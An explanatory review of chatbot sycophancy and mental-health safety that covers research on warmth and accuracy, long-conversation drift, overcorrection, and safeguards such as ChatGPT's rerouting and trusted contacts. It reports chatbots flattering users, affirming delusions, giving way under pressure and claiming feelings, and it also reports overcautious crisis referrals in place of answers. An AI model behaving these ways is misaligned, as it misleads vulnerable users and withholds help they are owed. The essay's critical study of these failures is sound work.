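A person can use a chatbot during a crisis that the chatbot didn't cause. Suppose two adults in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 200,000 people a year, and many would mention their new beliefs to the chatbot. People who are becoming manic may also talk more and sleep less, and a chatbot is available all night. In such cases the illness causes the heavy use. Drugs or a bereavement can also cause both the illness and the heavy use.

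*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot had supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin, the London psychiatrists who treated him, had his messages, which most doctors don't, and still judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

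None of this shows that chatbots play no part in these harms. Experiments have shown that agreement can make ordinary people surer of themselves, so it probably sometimes strengthens delusions too. The evidence that chatbots contribute is stronger for particular acts than for illnesses. When someone sends a message exactly as Claude wrote it, Claude clearly contributed to that message, even if the sender's relationship with the recipient would have ended anyway.

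To show that a chatbot raises the risk of a crisis, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, or with a safer version. One approach is to compare how people in a first psychotic episode used chatbots before any symptoms began with how people who stayed well used them, matching the groups for age and psychiatric history. The Vanderbilt study could not make this comparison because everyone in its three groups had a psychotic disorder. A difference between matched groups would be useful evidence, but people who confided in a chatbot might already have been at higher risk.

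Random assignment solves that problem, but it takes far more people than the month-long trials had. If one version of an assistant led to a crisis in one user in 10,000 and another version in two, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the companies have that many users. They could not ethically give people a version they believed was dangerous, but when they release a safer one, they could give it to a random half of users first and compare the two groups.

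To test whether a safer assistant leads to fewer crises among users, researchers would have to measure crises outside the chat, for example with follow-up surveys or, with users' consent, health records. If the safer assistant seemed colder, users might confide in it less. A detector that used only their messages would then find fewer signs of crisis, even if just as many people were in one.

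## Training models to support users without endorsing what they say

An assistant can be safer without being colder if it is trained to acknowledge that a user is hurt, frightened or angry without automatically confirming what they think happened or approving what they plan to do about it. Users are rarely wrong about being hurt, but they may well be wrong about the cause or the remedy.

Suppose a user writes, "My sister forgot my birthday again. She obviously doesn't care about me, so I'm not going to her wedding." The message contains a feeling (hurt), a belief (the sister doesn't care) and a plan (to miss the wedding). The table shows three possible replies.

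| Reply | Feeling | Belief | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering: "You deserve better. She has shown you who she is, and staying away is a healthy boundary." | Acknowledged | Confirmed | Approved |
| Cold: "Forgetting a birthday doesn't show indifference. Missing the wedding would be an overreaction." | Ignored | Rejected | Rejected |
| Supportive but honest: "It hurts to be forgotten, especially more than once. I can't tell from this why she forgot, and missing the wedding would be hard to undo. Does she know how you feel?" | Acknowledged | Left open | Questioned |

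The flattering and cold replies are both flawed because they judge the sister on a few words from one side. The supportive reply leaves the decision to the user, who may have good reasons for staying away that the message doesn't mention.

Feelings and beliefs can be hard to separate. "It makes sense that you feel betrayed" sounds like sympathy, but it implies that somebody betrayed the user. The distinction matters most in counselling. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for mental health chatbots, warns that validating a client's distorted thinking just to build rapport may reinforce it or lead to risky behaviour. But its sycophancy score relies on how often a model rejects the user's action, so a cold rejection would score at least as well as a supportive one.

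### OpenAI's written guides to good and bad replies

In October 2025, OpenAI described how it trains ChatGPT to make this distinction with users in distress. Staff first map the ways a conversation could do harm, and measure them with tests, real conversations and user research. They then write detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies, and outside clinicians review them. OpenAI then trains the model further, changes the product where necessary, and measures again.

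More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part, some by writing ideal replies to sample messages and others by rating the models' replies. OpenAI also revised its Model Spec to say more explicitly that its models should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

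OpenAI published two sample replies. In one, a user prefers talking to AI to talking to real people, and the model answers that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". In the other, a terrified user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, writes that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", and suggests calming exercises, a friend, a doctor and a crisis line. Both replies treat the user's feeling separately from the belief. Both also end with a question that invites the user to keep talking to ChatGPT, which is slightly at odds with the first reply's aim of reducing reliance on it.

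OpenAI then compared the updated GPT-5 with older models in three ways. The second column below converts the automated scores into reductions in failing replies so they can be compared with the other results.

| Subject | Replies that met OpenAI's standard, August and October GPT-5 (automated) | Fall in failing replies (automated) | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) | Estimated fall in failing replies in real use |
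|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% | About 80% |

### Why the clinicians saw a smaller improvement

The automated tests compared October's GPT-5 with August's, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. OpenAI did not report GPT-4o's automated scores, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from the different baselines.

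The choice of test cases also favoured the new model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. When conversations are chosen because a model failed in them, some of those failures will have happened by chance, and almost any other version will do better on them.

The automated graders were language models that applied OpenAI's policies, which also guided the training. As with GPT-5's sycophancy score, the model may have learned partly to score well with its grader. Clinicians use their own judgement, so they can object to a reply that follows the policies but would be unhelpful to a patient.

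But clinicians' ratings can understate an improvement. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. Suppose that each clinician mislabels 15% of replies at random. Two of them would then agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, in the middle of OpenAI's range. If the true share of bad replies fell from 50% to 10%, a drop of four fifths, the clinicians' labels would show this:

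before: 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 50%
after: 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22%

The measured drop would be 56%. Even a model that never gave a bad reply would seem to give one 15% of the time. So the 39–52% drop the clinicians found could reflect a considerably larger real improvement. But the calculation assumes every reply has a right label, and some of the disagreement was probably about what good care is.

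The update very likely improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, since all three kinds of evidence support this. The size of the improvement is uncertain, and the 92% and 97% are the least informative numbers in the table. Outside tests have been less favourable to ChatGPT. PsyPost's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* describes a study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, which found that chatbots tend to validate delusions instead of offering help. The ratio in the headline doesn't show what share of the free version's replies were inappropriate.

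A company's own taxonomy also limits what it will find. OpenAI's covers emergencies and attachment, and everyday advice may call for different strengths. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people who advise others for a living, including teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, rate replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, without knowing who or what had written them. The raters preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. This shows that a model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on the rest, but not that reducing sycophancy made the advice worse, because the two models differ in many ways.

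### Whether warmth makes a model less reliable

Companies want their assistants to be warm as well as honest. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asked for models that are "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic wrote in 2024 of a "warm relationship" between Claude and its users. A model can be warm without flattering users, but if warmth and agreement go together in the text that models learn from, training a model to be warmer may also make it agree with users more.

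Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They trained each model on the rewritten replies, then asked it questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

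The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on every kind of question. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase on ordinary questions was 7.4 points. The gap grew when users revealed something about themselves.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
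| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm models thus failed most often with the users who most needed a correct answer. A company could easily overlook this, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

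To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Telling a model to be warm had an effect similar to training it to be warm, but smaller and less consistent.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added a control that the earlier study lacked, in which models were trained on the original replies with their tone unchanged. On a test of common misconceptions, their three models' scores fell by 9, 9 and 3 points after training on the original replies, and by 9, 6 and 2 points after training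 on warm replies. They conclude that most of the damage came from the training data, which were long, meandering chats unlike the test questions.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters. The earlier study included only one model of that size, and it was the only one to lose general knowledge. Small models may get worse after almost any retraining of this kind. The cold-style control used three larger models, which did not generally get worse, so warmth remains the better explanation for those models.

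Shi and colleagues also tried to keep the warmth without the harm. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests and gave each subject its own tone: direct for maths, logic and law, firm where users pressed a mistaken view, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. They also made a version in which every reply was warm. Training on even this version hardly changed scores on trivia or misconceptions, which supports their view that mismatched data had caused much of the harm.

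Uniformly warm training still reduced honesty on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. With varied tones, they fell by 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third. Varied tones also reduced sycophancy, though the small Llama still gave non-sycophantic answers only 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7% before training. However, the uniformly warm models ranked as the most empathetic in 17 of 18 comparisons.

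Matching tone to the task recovers some honesty but loses some empathy, at least in small models. Nobody has yet shown a training method that fully preserves both. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. OpenAI's clinicians did something similar to the second when they wrote ideal replies. In OpenAI's tests, factual accuracy fell from 46% to 44% between the August and October versions of GPT-5, a change small enough to be due to chance.

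### Telling a model not to agree

A company can also give the model an instruction without changing the model itself. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests a mild instruction to consider whether a claim is correct and gently point out problems, and an assertive one that begins by ranking truthfulness and "useful disagreement" above the user's approval. Another approach is to change the user's message before the model answers it. Fortune (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute found models were less sycophantic when the user's statement was reworded as a question. "My sister doesn't care about me" would become "Does my sister care about me?", which gives the model less of an opinion to agree with.

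Instructions are easy and quick to change, but they reduce sycophancy only to a limited extent. Shi and colleagues tried eight, including one that warned against it. Under the best of them, GPT-4o-mini was still sycophantic in 89% of cases and the small Llama in 77%. The questions forced a choice between two answers, so these rates would not apply to ordinary conversation. Instructions were better at limiting the loss of accuracy that came with warmth. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm all the time cut its trivia score from 73% to 62%, but telling it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts gave it its best trivia score.

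### Long conversations

Good behaviour in a first reply may not last. A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a model that has already agreed ten times may be more likely to agree again.

Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, simulated conversations with users who held delusional beliefs. When told partway through to be honest, a model objected clearly, but once the user returned to the beliefs, it drifted back to affirming them within a few turns. It also drifted back after assessing its own behaviour. The model correctly criticised the same claims when shown them outside the conversation, so the problem was not a lack of knowledge. Luthra suspects that the earlier validating replies outweigh a brief correction, but did not test this. Most of the experiments used only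 one small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

Chat histories from real users fit that explanation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how 19 people with delusions and their chatbots influenced each other over more than 390,000 messages. A person's messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on the person lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages also kept influencing its later ones. Like Moore and colleagues' study of such histories, this study can't show what happens in other long chats.

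Models can become more agreeable even in conversations that don't involve delusions. Researchers at Penn State and MIT had 38 people use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, and found that the accumulated context made four of five models more agreeable. Users can also get a model to agree by persisting. Tianyu Jiang's team at the University of Cincinnati got chatbots to accept that the Earth is flat. Jiang said that a model refuses at first, "But you push a few turns and the models change", according to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026). The university said that companies have changed their models substantially since the team's study.

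The decline isn't inevitable. In a study reported by 404 Media, a researcher tested five models by posing as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user who believed reality was a computer simulation. The safer models grew more cautious as the conversation went on. OpenAI says its October 2025 model stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. It did not specify whether that means 95% of conversations or 95% of replies. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of failing, a 50-reply conversation would have a 92% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

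Testing a model on single messages therefore reveals little about how it responds to the users at greatest risk, who tend to have the longest conversations. An instruction that the model receives with every reply might work better than Luthra's one-off corrections, but a growing number of contrary examples would still work against it. Starting a new conversation removes those examples, unless the assistant carries over its memory of the old one.

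### Software that detects sycophancy

If training and instructions don't remove sycophancy, software might at least warn the user about it. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how well a detector can identify sycophancy from the reply alone. They asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, 30 times per choice, and kept the choices on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then they asked again in a new conversation, with the user stating a preference that contradicted the model's verdict. If the verdict flipped, they counted the reply as sycophantic.

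Flip rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. All eight closed models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, had rates of 17.5% or lower. Models flipped most often on education (39%), followed by relationships and work (both 32%), and least often on the environment (7%).

Some of those flips may be reasonable. If a user asks whether evening classes are a good idea and mentions wanting to take them, that wish is a reason to take them. Jiang and colleagues treat a user's preference as irrelevant, which makes more sense for a question about cleaning up after a dog than for one about how to spend a free evening.

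The best detector was right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose language models used as judges did little better than guessing, and trained detectors were less accurate on models that were not in their training data. Detection is hard because a reply that calls evening classes a bad idea looks much the same whether the model would have given it to everyone or only to someone who dislikes such classes. At 65% accuracy, a warning label would be wrong so often that users would learn to ignore it.

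A much better option for a company checking its own assistant is to ask the model the user's question again with the user's opinion removed and compare the two answers, as Jiang and colleagues did to label their data. Each check would take extra computing, but the company could check only a sample of conversations and wouldn't need to show users anything.

### How models released in 2026 score

Published results for recent models sound reassuring but give little detail. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 performed similarly to its earlier models on prompts about user well-being, and in July that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 got worse at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, and said it was working on the training of future models. The change protects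 people who use Anthropic's own app, but not necessarily those who use other companies' products built on the model, because those companies write their own instructions.

In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests and also refused fewer harmless ones. This comparison is more informative than a safety score alone, because a model can always become safer by refusing more. In GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies here.

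Independent tests suggest that models still often give way under pressure, though the leading assistants do so less. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a test in which UNESCO and University College London challenged 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly. All 15 abandoned a significant share of their answers, mostly at the first objection. The UNESCO report gave no results by model, so Illingworth tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations about three false climate claims. Only ChatGPT gave way, when Illingworth posed as a scientist. This test was small, covered a subject on which models have probably been trained heavily, and did not examine how they respond when a user describes a quarrel.

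### Overcorrection

Training or instructing a model to agree less can make it disagree when the user is right. Most of what users say is true, so even a small increase in needless disagreement can outweigh a large reduction in sycophancy. Suppose that 1,000 users each state a belief and 800 of them are right.

| | Correct beliefs wrongly disputed | Wrong beliefs wrongly accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
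| Before: disputes 2% of correct beliefs, accepts 60% of wrong ones | 16 | 120 | 136 |
| After: disputes 12% of correct beliefs, accepts 30% of wrong ones | 96 | 60 | 156 |

The change halves sycophancy but makes the model wrong more often. It could still be worthwhile if accepting a user's wrong belief does more harm than disputing a correct one, as it would for someone who plans to stop taking their medication. The change would only annoy a user checking a recipe.

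*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested the effect of adding an instruction against sycophancy to questions in which the user stated a wrong belief. In several settings, the models adopted the user's error less often, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without reasoning first, about a fifth of their previously correct answers turned into expressions of uncertainty. This was less common with reasoning, and Qwen was much less prone to it.

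Caution about distress can backfire in a similar way if it keeps a worried parent from getting an answer about a child's fever. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical questions, the small Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred users to crisis services instead of answering.

Doubting what users say harms some of them more than others. Most people who say that strangers are inserting thoughts into their heads are ill, but many people who say that a former partner is following them are telling the truth. A model would badly fail people in real danger if it had learned to treat every claim of persecution as a symptom, or if it always asked a frightened wife to consider her husband's point of view. The supportive reply to the message about the birthday works because little depends on whether the sister cares. When the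 user may be in danger, an assistant should help with safety first, which it can do without deciding whether the story is true.

A model can dispute a true statement or doubt an honest account without refusing anything, so the rates Anthropic and OpenAI publish for refusals of harmless requests wouldn't reveal this kind of failure. Evaluators could measure it with pairs of messages, matched in tone and detail, in which the user is right in one and wrong in the other. A model that had merely become more contrarian would do better when the user is wrong and worse when the user is right.

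## Product safeguards and their cost in user trust

Training doesn't prevent every harmful reply, so companies also build safeguards into the app around the model. These safeguards can interrupt people who are in no danger or take away something they value, which can make them trust the company less. The table shows how the main safeguards work, mostly in ChatGPT.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What the user sees |
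|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | A long session | A suggestion to take a break |
| Crisis-line referral | Talk of suicide or self-harm | A message that help is available, with a local helpline |
| Rerouting | A sensitive conversation with another model | Replies from a model that OpenAI considers safer |
| Parental controls | A parent links an account to a teenager's | Quiet hours and restricted settings (the parent may also get alerts) |
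| Age prediction | Signs that the user is under 18, such as hours of activity and topics | The teenage version of ChatGPT |
| Trusted contact | Signs that an enrolled adult may be at serious risk of self-harm | A warning that OpenAI may notify the contact |
| Age limit on a companion app | The app identifies the user as a minor | A refusal of access |
| "Not human" reminder | In California, three hours of use by a known minor | A notice that the chatbot is artificial |

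### Break reminders and crisis lines

ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since 2025, and *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (Axios, 2026) reports that teenagers now get these reminders more often. The reminders are barely intrusive, but users can ignore them. They also respond to time spent, which is a poor guide to harm because a reply that confirms a delusion takes seconds to read. Even the heaviest user in the trial by OpenAI and MIT averaged under 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would hardly ever have appeared. OpenAI's announcements don't report whether reminders shorten sessions or leave people better off, but a randomised trial could answer both questions.

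Crisis-line referrals address a more urgent danger, but they do little good if the rest of the conversation undermines them. ChatGPT periodically suggested a hotline to Adam Raine, yet Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its final messages to him included instructions that could help him end his life.

ChatGPT also misses people who need a referral. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, covers more than 4,000 prompts that testers sent from teenage accounts before and after OpenAI launched a new teenage version in August. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute considered warranted. Some of these misses may be matters of opinion, since even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about what a good reply was, but disagreement alone is unlikely to explain so many.

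Researchers don't yet know whether referrals help. To find out, they would need to learn whether people call the helpline and how they fare afterwards. California will require companies to report how many referrals they make, but that number could rise because more users are in distress, detection has improved, or the app shows the helpline to people who don't need it.

### Rerouting to a safer model

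In October 2025, OpenAI said it had begun to reroute sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This protects users who have chosen an older model, but it works only if the router detects the right conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a router that wrongly flagged 0.5% of other messages would make at least about ten wrong flags for every correct one.

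Rerouting a conversation by mistake does little harm if the safer model answers just as well in a similar voice, but it does more if someone who chose a model for its warmth mentions a bad day and suddenly gets a different personality. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it tells ChatGPT users about the switch. It also did not separate the effect of rerouting from that of the new model it released the same month, so there is no public evidence of what rerouting adds.

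### Parental controls and age limits

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, manage some settings and get alerts in what OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) calls "limited high-risk situations". The August 2026 launch added alerts about eating disorders.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account got an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI may want to avoid frightening parents over a single message, but a parent who relies on the alerts could assume that no alert means their child is fine. In this respect, a safeguard that often fails can be worse than none, because people trust it for protection it doesn't reliably provide.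 The institute gets some of its funding from the AI industry, including companies whose products it reviews, but says it has full editorial independence.

Parental controls work only if a family sets them up, so OpenAI also estimates users' ages. It considers how long the account has existed, when the person is active, what they talk about and the age they give. *OpenAI balances teen safety, privacy and age prediction in AI* reports that the company planned to treat users as under 18 when it was unsure. An adult wrongly classified as a teenager can prove their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking company, according to *OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT*. OpenAI accepts that adults lose some privacy as a result.

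A cautious system should mistake many adults for teenagers and few teenagers for adults. Yet the institute's testers registered accounts as adults, used them over many days and told ChatGPT that they were 13, and the accounts never switched. Testers may not behave like real teenagers in other ways, but few signals are clearer than a stated age. OpenAI has not published the system's error rates. On outcomes, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports only "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls, which shows that families use the controls but not that the controls protect anyone.

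Companion apps can exclude minors altogether. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, note that Character.AI announced a ban on under-18s in October 2025, after lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. A ban prevents harm to minors on that app if it keeps them out, but teenagers can lie about their age or move to an app with weaker rules. Nobody has shown whether those who lost access are now better off.

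### Trusted contacts

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adults nominate a friend or relative whom the company may alert in a crisis (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The contact has a week to accept the invitation. If automated monitoring then finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact first. Trained staff review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they share the concern, they send the contact a short message, without quotations from the chat, saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in with the user. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

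This design respects the user more than a secret alert would, because the user chooses the contact in advance and hears about the alert first. But people with nobody to nominate can't use it, and they may need help the most. An hour can be too long in an emergency. Users who know that staff may read the conversation, or that their contact may get a text, might stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot. OpenAI justifies the feature by citing expert advice that social connection protects against suicide, which is a good reason to try it, but it has published no results for the feature itself.

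### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Lawmakers often require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine, on the theory that people become attached because they forget. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, challenged this theory in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius doubts that reminders will do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot and so already know that it isn't human.

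The reminder may also hurt people who confide in a chatbot because they have nobody else. They are already distressed, and the reminder emphasises that their one confidant is fundamentally different and separate from them, as The Independent summarises the argument. Reminders might even encourage riskier disclosures. WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, reports the researchers' concern that people may tell a machine intimate things that the law would protect if they told a doctor or lawyer.

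The paper is an opinion piece, so these harms are hypotheses. The researchers want studies of when to withhold reminders and, according to MSUToday (2026), of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them. Their argument is also weaker for people who believe that a chatbot is conscious. Moore and colleagues studied the chat histories of people with delusions and found that the chatbots claimed or hinted that they were conscious or had feelings in about a fifth of their messages. A reminder every three hours can't do much against hundreds of messages that contradict it. Training the model not to make such claims removes the contradiction without interrupting anyone. OpenAI's rules for teenage users now require this, though the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT still talks like a friend to teenagers who treat it as one.

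### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. The new model was safer, but many users hated it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models that autumn, GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the person's condition. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", and other users called it cold.

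OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers within 24 hours, after they asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It later let people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people, and users protested again.

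*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person who used it as a creative partner called its loss without notice "a huge blow to business". Others said it calmed them when they felt low or had saved them from anxiety and depression. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) "cried all morning".

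These users have a reasonable case. Some had found comfort they weren't getting elsewhere, and OpenAI took it away overnight. Research on companion apps suggests that sudden withdrawal can itself do harm. Two papers, one by Lai and one by Keeman and Keeman, cite studies of Replika, whose users reported grief and betrayal after the company abruptly changed how their companions behaved. Strong grief may be a sign of dependence, and sudden withdrawal is more dangerous for dependent users because they have more to lose.

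The posts can't show how many users felt this way, because Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts on X, all using a protest hashtag. They also can't show whether GPT-4o was good for those users. Claude users who had adopted false beliefs gave thumbs-up ratings, which suggests that people can feel helped by something that harms them. If a model makes people fond of it, their protests are weak evidence that it should stay available.

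In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) analysed 668,000 Reddit posts about AI systems and found a backlash around GPT-5, followed by a recovery around GPT-5.1. But the negative share of posts about OpenAI had been rising for years, from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, so one safer model can't have caused all of the company's loss of goodwill.

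### Had the new model lost its empathy?

Keeman and Keeman tested the complaint by running 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model in the GPT-5 family. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

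The difference in empathy was not significant, but the other two differences were. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that the scoring rules reserve for professionals. When the user described panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for safe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

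Keeman and Keeman go too far in concluding that users mistook a change in safety for a loss of empathy. They did not test the model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and they told every model to "be warm". Empathy scores were already close to 9, which left little room for a difference to show. The judge ran on the researchers' own commercial platform and rated replies to scripted strangers, whereas the people who protested had talked to GPT-4o for months. Those protesters may have missed its familiar manner, which an empathy score doesn't measure. The finding about crises is more useful because it suggests that bringing back GPT-4o reduced safety.

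In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people came to like impersonal assistants more over time, so some users might have come to like GPT-5 if OpenAI had waited. The recovery on Reddit fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that users preferred the warmer GPT-5.1.

OpenAI was under commercial pressure not to wait. Its "Code Orange" memo of October 2025 set a goal of 5% more daily users, but several safeguards reduce daily use when they work, because users take a break for a few days or talk to a friend instead. The same month, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. The improved test results OpenAI published that month showed fewer bad replies, but they did not show that crises among users had fallen.

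### Which design choices preserve trust

Users objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to the new model. In Lai's sample, 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The posts that mentioned losing a choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 51.6% used the language of rights. Some of this link comes from Lai's method, which counted talk of choice and consent as rights language. But keeping GPT-4o available from the start would plausibly have removed one grievance, even if GPT-5 had been the same. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study of the movement, also found that users discussed both the model and OpenAI's conduct.

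User control therefore has the best evidence, though that evidence is only correlational. User control also conflicts most directly with protecting users. The people most attached to an old model are the most likely to keep it, and a user can remove a trusted contact just before a crisis. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of participants wanted to continue with the sycophantic assistant. Companies can reduce the conflict by letting users choose the assistant's tone but not whether it confirms delusions. This separation is imperfect because training a model to be warm can also make it agree with users more.

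Advance notice seems to help less than one might expect. Paying users had six months to switch gradually from GPT-4o, and OpenAI gave 15 days' warning before retiring it, but people still protested. They might have protested more without notice, but nobody has compared retirements with and without it. Lai suggests also offering archives of old conversations or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. How long a model stays available also matters. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, so anyone who had settled for its warmer manner had to adjust again.

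There is even less evidence about how explaining a change affects trust. In August 2025, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model, and some users attributed the change to greed. Users might have been more forgiving if OpenAI had said that GPT-5 agreed with people less because too much agreement had hurt some of them. They might also have found that explanation condescending, since one user compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent". A company could test this by randomly assigning users to receive different explanations of the same change.

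A safeguard can also bring in outside help without ending the conversation. An assistant that answers a confession with a phone number and then refuses to talk may confirm the person's belief that nobody wants to listen. Trusted Contact avoids this by suggesting what the user might say to the contact, while ChatGPT can keep talking with the user. This is sensible, but no published trial shows that it gets more people to accept help. A comforting conversation may also give the user a reason to put off the call.

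### What the law requires

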